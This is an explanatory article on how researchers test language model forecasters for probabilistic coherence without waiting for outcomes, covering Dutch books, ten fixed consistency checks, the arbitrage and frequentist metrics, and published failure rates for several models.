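# Testing language model forecasts for coherence when only some related questions have been asked

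## Coherent probabilities and the problem of scattered questions

A language model can forecast by giving a probability for a yes/no question about the future. Its answers to related questions can contradict one another, and anyone who knows how the questions are related can show this before any of them resolves, meaning before the true answer is known. Such tests check for coherence, which requires that all the stated probabilities fit a single probability distribution.

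Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster that gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. This contradiction can lose the forecaster money under what Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, call the fair-price assumption. Whoever gives an event probability *q* should be willing to pay up to *q* dollars for a contract that pays $1 if the event occurs, and to sell that contract for *q* dollars or more. So the forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a contract on each party's win. A trader who sells it both contracts collects $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents, or the full $1.20 if a third candidate wins.

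Suppose instead that the forecaster gives each party 40%. The trader could then buy both contracts for 80 cents and collect $1 if either party wins. That profit is certain only if nobody else can win. If there is a third candidate on the ballot, the trader could lose the 80 cents, and the two probabilities are compatible because they leave 20% for that candidate.

### Possible worlds, coherence and Dutch books

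A *forecaster* is a language model, or a system built on one, that returns a probability for a yes/no question. The system may add a search engine or average several runs. The *question set* is the questions for which someone has collected the forecaster's probabilities.

As the 40% case shows, whether two probabilities contradict each other depends on which outcomes are possible. Each of these outcomes is a *possible world*, meaning a logically consistent combination of yes/no answers to all the questions. (Some papers call them atoms.) Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example with two questions: will a candidate win by at least 1% of the vote, and will the same candidate win by at least 5%? Two yes/no questions have four combinations of answers, but a candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so "no" to the first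 and "yes" to the second cannot occur together. That leaves three possible worlds: the candidate clears neither margin, only the lower one, or both.

Stated probabilities are *coherent* when at least one probability distribution over the possible worlds reproduces them. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, put this formally for any finite list of events $E_1, \dots, E_n$. The stated probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are coherent just in case some probability measure $\mu$ satisfies

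$$p_i = \mu(E_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

With finitely many worlds, $\mu$ assigns each world a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.50 to the 1% margin and 0.30 to the 5% margin. Weights of 0.30 on "clears both", 0.20 on "clears only the lower one" and 0.50 on "clears neither" reproduce both probabilities. If the forecaster swapped the two numbers, no valid weights would exist, because "clears both" would need weight 0.50, which would leave "clears only the lower one" with a weight of −0.20.

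A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the stated probabilities that makes the forecaster lose in every possible world. Another name for the same thing is a sure loss. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, writes the trader's payoff from a single bet in world $\omega$ as

$$b_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the stake and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ equals 1 if the event occurs in that world and 0 if it does not. A positive stake means that the trader buys the contract, a negative stake that the trader sells it. The stakes form a Dutch book if these payoffs add up to a positive number in every world. In the case of the two parties at 60%, both stakes are −1, and the sum is 1.20 minus the number of those parties that win, which is 0 or 1. Against the swapped election margins, the trader buys the 1% contract for 30 cents and sells the 5% contract for 50. That leaves 20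 cents in hand, and whenever the trader has to pay out on the second contract, the first one pays the trader the same amount.

In both examples the incoherent numbers came with a winning set of bets. A theorem that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti guarantees that this always happens. For finitely many events:

> Stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists.

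A single Dutch book, meaning a set of bets that wins against the forecaster whatever happens, is enough to show incoherence. Finding that none exists is also informative. As Andrews stresses, the forecaster's answers then satisfy every constraint the probability axioms place on them, so no further test of the same answers can show incoherence. A computer can search exhaustively for a Dutch book with a linear program.

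Philosophers have often criticized the betting argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a "sure loss" is a loss only if somebody places and settles the bets. A person with incoherent opinions can refuse to bet, and a trader who took the wrong side of every contract would hand that person a sure gain. These objections bear on whether incoherence makes a person irrational. They weaken a test of language models much less, because nobody trades in such a test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the trader's profit only to measure how incoherent a set of answers is. They also describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, whether or not those responses correspond to beliefs.

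### Why test without outcomes

The direct way to judge a forecaster is to ask it about the future, wait, and compare. The usual yardstick is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - Y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that is certain and wrong every time scores 1. If the Democrats win, the forecaster that gave each party a 60% chance scores (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 0.26.

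No one can compute this number until the questions resolve. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that this can take months or years, which is too slow for anyone comparing new models as they come out. For some of the forecasts that matter most to planning, the result would come too late to be useful. Researchers can test coherence on the day a model makes its forecasts. The consistency benchmark that Paleka, Sudhir and their co-authors released in 2024 contains 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar scored the coherence of forecasts about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead.

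Agreement with expert humans used to be a rough substitute for outcomes in judging a model's forecasts, but it is now a weaker one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people with outstanding forecasting records, on a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. The institute last collected those people's predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation. But if the best models are about as good as the best people, a disagreement between them no longer shows which is wrong.

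The common shortcut is a backtest, in which researchers take a question whose answer they already know, try to restrict the model to information from before the event, and score its forecast. Paleka and colleagues catalogue the ways the answer can still reach the model. Sometimes the model can infer it from the question. Suppose someone in 2025 backtests a forecaster on the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the question is being graded in 2025 can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. Search results can also reveal later events, as when a search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page about a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. And developers publish training cutoff dates as guidance for users, but don't guarantee that a model has seen nothing later.

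Many researchers look for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still showed the pattern that an auditor would read as leakage, because a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many there are, cannot separate this effect from memorization. Even partial memorization can inflate a score substantially. In their model of leakage, a forecast that moves halfway from the value it would have had without leakage to the true outcome gets three quarters of the improvement that full memorization would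 bring. They also show how to repair a backtest, but the repair requires a reliable cutoff date or a second model known to be free of leakage.

Coherence tests don't use outcomes, so they avoid most of this trouble, but leaked answers can still make a model look better than it is on past questions. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that had memorized every answer would score zero on their measure of incoherence, because its forecasts would all be zeros and ones that were perfectly consistent with each other. This problem doesn't arise on questions that nobody can answer yet.

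A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its answers are absurd, but they never conflict. How closely coherence tracks accuracy in practice is an empirical question.

### Questions that arrive one at a time

Textbook probability offers plenty of identities to check. The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. For any two events,

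$$P(E) + P(F) = P(E \text{ or } F) + P(E \text{ and } F).$$

The first identity needs two answers and the second needs four. If one of the four is missing, the second identity has an unknown and can't be used as an equation to check the other three.

The set of questions a model is asked is usually *incomplete*, meaning that it lacks some of the related questions a given coherence check needs. One user asks about an election and another, in a separate conversation, about interest rates. Prediction markets list questions that interest their traders, and benchmarks inherit that selection. Yuan and colleagues observe that forecasting systems typically receive each question independently, and Andrews and Sarkar ask their questions one at a time to mimic users who share no context.

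Researchers get around this by writing the missing questions themselves. In *Consistency Checks*, Paleka and colleagues had a language model pair each base question with its negation and expand pairs of base questions into groups of four that fit the identity above. The forecaster then answered every question in each group. This works well in a laboratory study, but combining questions at random produces strange ones. One example from the paper is whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid such questions, the researchers ranked 2,000 candidate combinations by relevance and kept the top 200 for each check.

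The larger limitation is that the forecaster must still be available to query. The same researchers wanted to include an earlier forecasting system in their comparison but could not, because the interfaces it depended on had been shut down. Often only a log remains of the questions people happened to ask and the forecaster's answers. Even when the system is still running, its answers today may rest on different news from those in the log, and a conflict between them would then prove little. A useful test therefore has to work with the scattered answers already in the log.

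A small example shows the difficulty. It has three underlying events, all with the same deadline:

- A: the central bank cuts its interest rate by June.
- B: the finance minister leaves office by June.
- C: the government calls an early election by June.

The model receives three questions in separate conversations, and nobody asks it about A, B or C alone. The "or" in each question includes the case where both parts hold.

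| Question | In short | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut its rate by June, or the finance minister leave by June? | A or B | 0.80 |
| Will the central bank make no cut by June, or the government call an early election by June? | not A, or C | 0.70 |
| Will the finance minister leave by June, or the government call an early election by June? | B or C | 0.35 |

The second question has a practical use, though it looks artificial. Its answer is "no" only if there is a rate cut without an early election, and an investor whose position loses money only in that situation would want to know the probability. The 0.70 is not the probability of an election *given* a rate cut.

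None of the three numbers looks wrong by itself, and the standard identities do not help. No question in the table is the negation of another, and a "yes" to one does not guarantee a "yes" to either of the others. The identity for two events would need at least one more answer, such as the probability that the first two statements are both true. The model has answered only three of the many questions that could be asked about these events. Three events can come out in eight ways, and each way of sorting those eight outcomes into "yes" and "no" corresponds to a different question. That makes 256 questions, or 254 without the two whose answers are trivial.

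The probabilities 0.80, 0.70 and 0.35 are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the eight outcomes so that those with A or B add up to 0.80, those with C or without A add up to 0.70, and those with B or C add up to 0.35. If this is impossible, then by de Finetti's theorem some set of bets on these three answers alone would make the forecaster lose money whatever the outcome in June.

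## Checks on fixed groups of related questions

A *fixed check* is a type of coherence test that tests for one known relation in a complete group of questions. The group is always complete because the researchers write every question the test needs.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed the idea for models that outperform the people who judge them. People can't tell which of such a model's answers are right, but they can still see when two answers contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It should then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team has to do that to win the tournament. If it gives less, at least one of the two answers is wrong, although the check cannot show which. The same reasoning works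 outside forecasting. For instance, a chess program should evaluate a position the same way after the players swap sides.

For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues used four checks. They asked about an event and its negation, about the same event in different words, and about quantities that can move only one way over time, such as the men's 100-metre world record. They also tested Bayes' rule, which links the probability of one event given another to the probability of the second given the first. Each check had its own score between 0 and 1. The negation score was the distance between the sum of the two forecasts and 1. The score for world records was a rescaled rank correlation between forecasts and years. There is no obvious way to compare a 0.2 on one scale with a 0.2 on the other.

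The negation score can also be the same for contradictions of very different severity. If a forecaster gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The difference is also 0.1 if the forecaster gives them 0.89 and 0.01, but this contradiction is much sharper, because a probability of 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, whereas 0.89 for the event implies odds of about 8 to 1.

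In *Consistency Checks*, Paleka and colleagues expanded the list to ten checks and scored all of them with the same two metrics.

### The ten checks

In the table, *E*, *F* and *G* are events, and *P*(*E*) is the probability that the forecaster states for *E*.

| Check | Questions in the group | Condition on the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | E; not E | $P(E) + P(\text{not } E) = 1$ |
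| Paraphrase | E; the same event reworded as E′ | $P(E) = P(E')$ |
| Consequence | E; F, where E implies F | $P(E) \le P(F)$ |
| And-or | E; F; E and F; E or F | $P(E) + P(F) = P(E \text{ or } F) + P(E \text{ and } F)$ |
| And | E; F; E and F | $\max(P(E)+P(F)-1,\,0) \le P(E \text{ and } F) \le \min(P(E), P(F))$ |
| Or | E; F; E or F | $\max(P(E), P(F)) \le P(E \text{ or } F) \le \min(1,\,P(E)+P(F))$ |
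| But | E; F but not E; E or F | $P(E \text{ or } F) = P(E) + P(F \text{ but not } E)$ |
| Conditional | E; F given E; E and F | $P(E)\,P(F \mid E) = P(E \text{ and } F)$ |
| Double conditional | E; F given E; G given E and F; all three | $P(E)\,P(F \mid E)\,P(G \mid E \text{ and } F) = P(E \text{ and } F \text{ and } G)$ |
| Expected evidence | E; F; E given F; E given not F | $P(E) = P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid \text{not } F)\,(1-P(F))$ |

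Seven of the conditions are equations. The other three (consequence, "and", "or") are inequalities, so they allow a range of forecasts. If a forecaster gives *E* 70% and *F* 60%, the "and" check accepts any probability from 30% to 60% for both happening.

The last three checks use conditional questions, which count only if their condition comes true. One of the researchers' groups for the expected evidence check has four questions. The first two are whether the space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. The other two repeat the space industry question, once on the condition that the Democrats win and once on the condition that they don't. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 50% chance of winning, and gives the industry a 20% chance of passing $1 trillion if they win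 and a 10% chance if they don't. Its unconditional forecast for the industry must then be 15% to be coherent.

Several checks are needed to catch even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a forecaster passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It also passes the consequence, and-or, "and" and "or" checks. It fails only the "but" check, because 50% is not 50% plus 50%, and the two conditional checks, because half of 50% is 25%.

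### Building complete groups

Paleka and colleagues built the groups from *base questions*, each about a single event. They collected more than 500 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and kept the 242 that passed a quality filter. They had a language model write others from news articles. Most questions derived from a news story have the answer "yes", since the story reports something that happened. To offset this, the model also wrote variants with the names changed, for example by turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. The model produced 2,621 questions in total, of which the researchers used 1,000. They needed the outcomes of these questions only to compare coherence with accuracy later. For their 2028 benchmark, they had a model write the base questions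 from a list of topics.

A model (GPT-4o) then writes the other questions in each group. Combining questions is difficult because each one comes with detailed rules for deciding the answer, and the combined question must include the rules of both parts. The model's instructions are to keep every relevant detail, since the forecaster will see the combined question without the originals. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to pick one of the two, so the instructions are to ask whether *either* of the following will occur, and then list them.

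The model also produces the relevance ranking that screens out strange combinations. Paleka and colleagues ask it for reasons why somebody might care about a combination, and then for a score from 0 to 10. Their instructions say that someone might well ask whether Donald Trump wins the 2024 election and US growth exceeds 3.5% in 2025, since one could affect the other. They also give an example that hardly anyone would ask about, a Trump win together with a new deadlift record.

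Another call to the model then checks each group and rejects it if the questions don't have the intended relation. A mistake at this step would make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. The verification instructions include an example of a pair that the model should reject. The first question is whether at least half of the world's people will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by then. A "yes" to the first guarantees a "yes" to the second only if the world's population is at least 6 billion in 2050, an assumption that isn't in either question.

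The forecaster then answers each question without seeing the others in its group. One version of the prompt asks only for a number between 0 and 1, and another has the forecaster reason first. The researchers tested most forecasters on 500 groups for each of the ten checks, but tested the expensive o1-preview on only 50 per check. One group for every check adds up to 30 questions, so a full evaluation with 500 groups per check takes up to 15,000 forecasts. The last step is to score each group.

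### The logarithmic arbitrage metric

At fixed prices, the profit from a Dutch book can't measure how bad a contradiction is, because it has no upper limit. Against the forecaster that gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, a trader keeps 10 cents on every pair of contracts, so selling ten thousand pairs earns $1,000. A forecaster whose two numbers add up to 1.001 would lose just as much to a trader who sold a hundred times as many contracts. The largest possible profit is therefore zero for coherent forecasts and infinite for all others. Andrews and Sarkar address this by capping the stakes, and Paleka and colleagues by letting the prices change.

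They borrow a device from prediction markets that Hanson (2007) describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. A *market maker* is a trader or a program that always stands ready to buy and sell. In Hanson's design the price rises with every purchase and falls with every sale, so each further contract in the same direction is a worse deal than the one before. The payment rule is simple. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $r$ receives

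$$\log\frac{r}{p} \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \log\frac{1-r}{1-p} \ \text{ if it does not},$$

where a negative amount is a loss and log is the natural logarithm. Moving a price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 18 cents if the event happens and costs 22 cents if it doesn't, when the scale of the market is $1. The trader is in effect receiving the logarithmic score of the new price and paying the score of the old one, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains. The market maker's losses have a ceiling. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), a market maker that starts with equal prices on *n* outcomes can lose at most log *n* times the scale. For a yes/no question that opens at 50% on the $1 scale, this comes to 69 cents, however much people trade.

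The *logarithmic arbitrage metric* is the profit a trader can guarantee against a market maker of this kind that starts at the stated probabilities. For the negation check a few lines of algebra give it exactly. Let $p$ be the forecast for an event and $q$ the forecast for its negation. The trader moves the price of the event to $r$ and the price of the negation to $1-r$. (Prices that don't add up to 1 are also allowed, but for any such pair some matching pair does at least as well in both possible worlds and better in one.)

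If the event happens, the event's market pays $\log(r/p)$. The negation is then false, and its price has moved from $q$ to $1-r$, so its market pays $\log\big(r/(1-q)\big)$. The total is

$$\log\frac{r}{p} + \log\frac{r}{1-q} = \log\frac{r^2}{p(1-q)}.$$

If the event does not happen, the same steps give

$$\log\frac{1-r}{1-p} + \log\frac{1-r}{q} = \log\frac{(1-r)^2}{(1-p)q}.$$

A higher $r$ raises the profit in the world where the event happens and lowers it in the other. The trader wants the smaller of the two profits to be as large as possible, which means choosing the $r$ that makes them equal:

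$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{p(1-q)}} = \frac{1-r}{\sqrt{(1-p)q}}.$$

Write $S$ for the sum of the two square roots, $\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}$. The solution is $r = \sqrt{p(1-q)}\,/\,S$. Putting this back into either total leaves $\log(1/S^2)$, so the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\log\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\Big).$$

When the forecasts add up to 1, $1-q$ equals $p$ and the square roots become $p$ and $1-p$, so $S$ is 1 and the profit is zero. For any other pair, $S$ is less than 1 and the profit is positive.

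With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, the square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477. They sum to 0.9949, so $V$ is 0.0102. The trader earns this by pushing the event's price down from 0.50 to about 0.45 and the negation's price down from 0.60 to about 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the event market and gains 11.7 cents on the negation market. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the event market and loses 8.6 cents on the negation market. The trader's profit is about one cent in both cases.

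Paleka and colleagues count a group as failing if the metric is 0.01 (one cent) or more. This threshold is a judgment call, chosen to match a forecaster that gives the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. The leading models of 2024 often exceeded it. Some tolerance is sensible, because an election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Those two answers would score 0.0004 if treated as a pair of paraphrases.

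The other checks follow the same recipe. For any group of $n$ questions with stated probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the metric is

$$V = \max_{r_1,\dots,r_n}\ \min_{\omega \in \Omega}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\omega).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the list of possible worlds, and $g_i(\omega)$ is the trader's profit on question $i$ in world $\omega$. This profit is $\log(r_i/p_i)$ if the answer is yes, $\log\big((1-r_i)/(1-p_i)\big)$ if it is no, and zero for a conditional question whose condition failed. The trader chooses new prices for all the questions so that its total profit in the worst-case world is as large as possible.

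For the conditional check, the possible worlds are "*E* and *F*", "*E* without *F*" and "no *E*", and the question about *F* given *E* pays nothing if *E* doesn't happen. Paleka and colleagues solve this case exactly, and their result amounts to treating the product $P(E)\,P(F \mid E)$ and the stated $P(E \text{ and } F)$ as two forecasts for the same event. If a forecaster gives *E* 50%, *F* given *E* 60% and both together 20%, its first two answers imply 30% for both, and it fails the check with a score of 0.013. For most of the remaining checks the algebra is too complicated, so a computer gradually adjusts the prices, keeping the profit equal in all possible worlds, until the profit can't increase further. The final prices are coherent, and the researchers also used them to build a forecaster that corrects its own answers.

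Since every check now uses the same unit, the researchers can average scores across checks. However, the common threshold allows larger gaps in percentage points on some checks than on others. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two events 50%, both together 25%, and at least one of them 63%. The two sides of the and-or condition then add up to 100% and 88%. This group passes despite the 12-point gap, while a negation pair with forecasts around 50% fails with a 10-point gap. The and-or condition involves four forecasts, so small errors can add up to a larger gap than in a negation pair, which involves only two.

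### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues also score every group in a second way, which uses a statistical model to decide how much noise to tolerate. They imagine a forecaster that runs an excellent simulator of the world *n* times and reports the fraction of runs in which an event occurred. With 400 runs and a true probability of 50%, its answer will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points.

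This sampling forecaster is as good as its simulator allows, but it constantly contradicts itself by small amounts because it runs a new batch of simulations for each question. If it reused the same 400 runs, each run would count either for the event or for its negation, so the two fractions would always add up to 1. The *frequentist metric* measures whether a real forecaster's contradictions are larger than those expected from this imaginary forecaster.

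For negation, the errors in the two answers are independent, so their variances add. The standard deviation of the sum $p + q$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{n}},$$

with the stated forecasts standing in for the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Dividing the observed gap by this number shows how many standard deviations the forecaster is off. The researchers leave out *n*, so that the score doesn't depend on it, and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when both forecasts are certain:

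$$v = \frac{|p + q - 1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p) + q(1-q) + 0.001}}.$$

The threshold depends on the number of simulations, *n*. With *n* = 400 and a limit of 2.58 standard deviations, which the sampling forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time, a group fails if $v$ is greater than 2.58/√400, or 0.129. The tests for the other equations work the same way but use a different formula for the standard deviation. A forecaster that satisfies an inequality passes automatically. If it violates one, the test measures how far it is from the nearest permitted value.

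The two metrics agree closely on negation pairs:

| Event | Negation | Gap | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | pass |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.128 | pass |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | fail |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.288 | fail |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | fail |

Both metrics rate forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 as much more inconsistent than 0.50 and 0.60, although the two pairs got the same score under the older measure. For forecasts away from 0 and 1, the arbitrage metric is roughly half the square of the frequentist one, so when the frequentist score is ten times as large, the arbitrage score is about a hundred times as large. Averages of the arbitrage metric therefore depend heavily on a few bad contradictions. The difference between the metrics grows near 0 and 1. A forecaster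 that gives both an event and its negation a probability of zero has an infinite arbitrage score, because the market maker would be offering free bets on both outcomes, one of which must happen.

The researchers chose the figure of 400 simulations so that the two thresholds would roughly coincide. They did not estimate how much any particular model's answers vary from run to run, which they leave to later work. A failed group therefore doesn't show whether the model's forecasts are systematically inconsistent or just vary randomly. Repeating the same question can help separate the two. Fluri and colleagues did this for their paraphrase check, asking the model the identical question four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

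### When the group is incomplete

None of the ten checks applies to the three questions about the rate cut, the finance minister and the early election ("A or B", "not A, or C" and "B or C"). None of the questions negates, implies or paraphrases another, and none is the "and" or the "or" of the other two, as the and, or and but checks require. The and-or check needs a fourth question, and the remaining checks need conditional questions, which nobody asked. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model can pass their checks and still have flaws the checks missed. Here the model would have no recorded failures only because none of the checks could be run.

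Later work has mostly kept to complete groups. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reuses the ten checks and both metrics, on the questions that resolve by 2028, to compare a small model before and after training it to forecast. Yuan and colleagues take questions from an existing benchmark and have a model write a cluster of new ones around each. A cluster contains the question's negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a chain of increasingly general events. They acknowledge that their method needs someone to supply the relations between questions and handles only these three kinds.

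The general formula for the arbitrage metric does not use negation or any other relation in the table. It needs only the stated probabilities and a list of possible worlds, so it can be applied to the three questions that the forecaster did answer, where the possible worlds are the eight ways A, B and C can turn out.

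## How often models fail the fixed checks

Published failure rates on fixed checks range from a few percent to well over half. Newer models tend to fail less often, but the rates also depend on how large a contradiction has to be before researchers count it.

### Early results

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran their four checks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using 380 groups of questions. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. A group failed if its score was above 0.2. For an event and its negation, this means the two forecasts added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

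| Check | Groups | GPT-3.5 Turbo failed | GPT-4 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than the older model on everything except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors even if models improve drastically. But the scoring makes the Bayes figures look worse beside the others. Bayes' rule requires $P(E \mid F)\,P(F)$ to equal $P(F \mid E)\,P(E)$, and the score is the square root of the difference between them. A difference of 0.04 therefore reaches the threshold of 0.2, while a negation pair has to be off by 0.2.

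The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write out the opposite question first and then answer both. Its failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation pairs, but rose to 17.3% on paraphrases and 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only five more failed groups, so both may be due to chance, but the improvement didn't carry over to the other checks.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, half of them about English weather and half about politics, the economy and technology. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero for a coherent forecaster, such as $P(E) + P(F) - P(E \text{ or } F) - P(E \text{ and } F)$. How far a sum was from zero depended on the balance of its plus and minus terms, as it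 does when people answer such questions.

A pull toward 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster imagines an event eight times, counts how often it happens, and then adds one "yes" and one "no" to the count out of caution. An event with a true probability of 30% gets an estimate of 34% on average, one with 20% gets 26%, and one with 50% stays at 50%. If these events are *E*, "*F* but not *E*" and "*E* or *F*", the first two estimates should add up to the third, 50%, but they add up to 60%. The same pull cancels out in the and-or identity, which has two terms on each side. Averaging more answers would not remove this error, because every answer has the same bias. The larger models deviated less from zero than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

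### The ten checks on o1-mini and GPT-4o

Paleka and colleagues published detailed results for o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. For each check they used 200 groups built from questions on forecasting sites and 300 built from news articles. They also tested GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning on their benchmark of events that resolve by 2028. The table gives the share of groups that scored 0.01 or more on the logarithmic arbitrage metric.

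| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, events by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

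o1-mini failed the negation check about five times as often as GPT-4 had the year before, but the newer test was stricter. For forecasts near 50%, it allows the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to just under 10 percentage points more or less than 100%, half of what Fluri and colleagues allowed. It allows less near 0% and 100%, so a forecaster that gives an event 2% and its negation 93% fails, although the total is off by only 5 points. Still, many of o1-mini's contradictions must have been large, because its average score on the negation pairs from forecasting sites was 0.07, the score for giving an event 50% and its negation 75%.

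The consequence and "and" checks have the lowest failure rates, probably because they accept a range of answers. GPT-4o failed the "but" check more often than the and-or check, as we would expect if its forecasts were pulled toward 50%. o1-mini failed the two checks about equally often.

The 2028 benchmark starts from 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum before January 2028 on joining the European Union. Paleka and colleagues expanded these into 300 groups for each check. A developer could train a model to pass these particular checks, so the researchers suggest that future benchmarks keep some questions secret.

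### Separate chats and a single chat

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested whether a model contradicts itself less when it can see its earlier answers. They took questions from ForecastBench and wrote ten groups for each of three checks: an event and its negation, two wordings of the same event, and a series of six thresholds, such as Nvidia's share price falling below $150, $140 and so on down to $100. They asked the models each group twice, once with each question in a separate new chat and once with all the questions in the same chat. The models had to reply with a single number.

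The three models differ in age and in how they answer. Qwen 2.5 32B dates from 2024 and doesn't reason first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, ran on a low reasoning setting, and Gemma 4 31B, from 2026, ran with reasoning switched on. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and check had a failure rate above 50%. These are some of the contradictions:

| Pair of questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
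|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; China does not | 35%; 88% | 15%; 80% | 20%; 90% |
| India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 before 2027; its death toll reaches four figures | 3%; 10% | 20%; 10% | 20%; 10% |
| Nvidia closes below $150 in 2026; below $140 | 80%; 90% | 70%; 80% | 30%; 60% (for $140 and $130) |

Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a failure, however small, so their rates are hard to compare with earlier ones. On the Taiwan questions, Gemini's answers add up to 123% and would fail any of the tests described so far. Gemma's add up to 95%, which scores 0.004 on the arbitrage metric and would pass the check that Paleka and colleagues used. The series of thresholds is also demanding because it contains 15 pairs of forecasts, and it fails if a single pair is in the wrong order.

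At least one of the rewordings also changes the meaning. It asks whether federal courts will "block" certain restrictions on mail-in ballots, and then whether they will "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% are perfectly reasonable, but they count as a contradiction. (Gemini and Gemma both rated striking down as more likely than blocking, which is hard to defend on either reading.)

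In a single chat, the failures fell sharply for all three models, to 3 of the 30 groups for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no shared record to keep their answers consistent across conversations. A single chat makes the task much easier, because a model that has just given an event 35% can use that answer to give its negation 65%. The separate-chat results are the relevant ones for forecasts that different users collect in different conversations. The experiment can't show how much reasoning helps, because the only model without it is also the oldest.

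### The law of total probability

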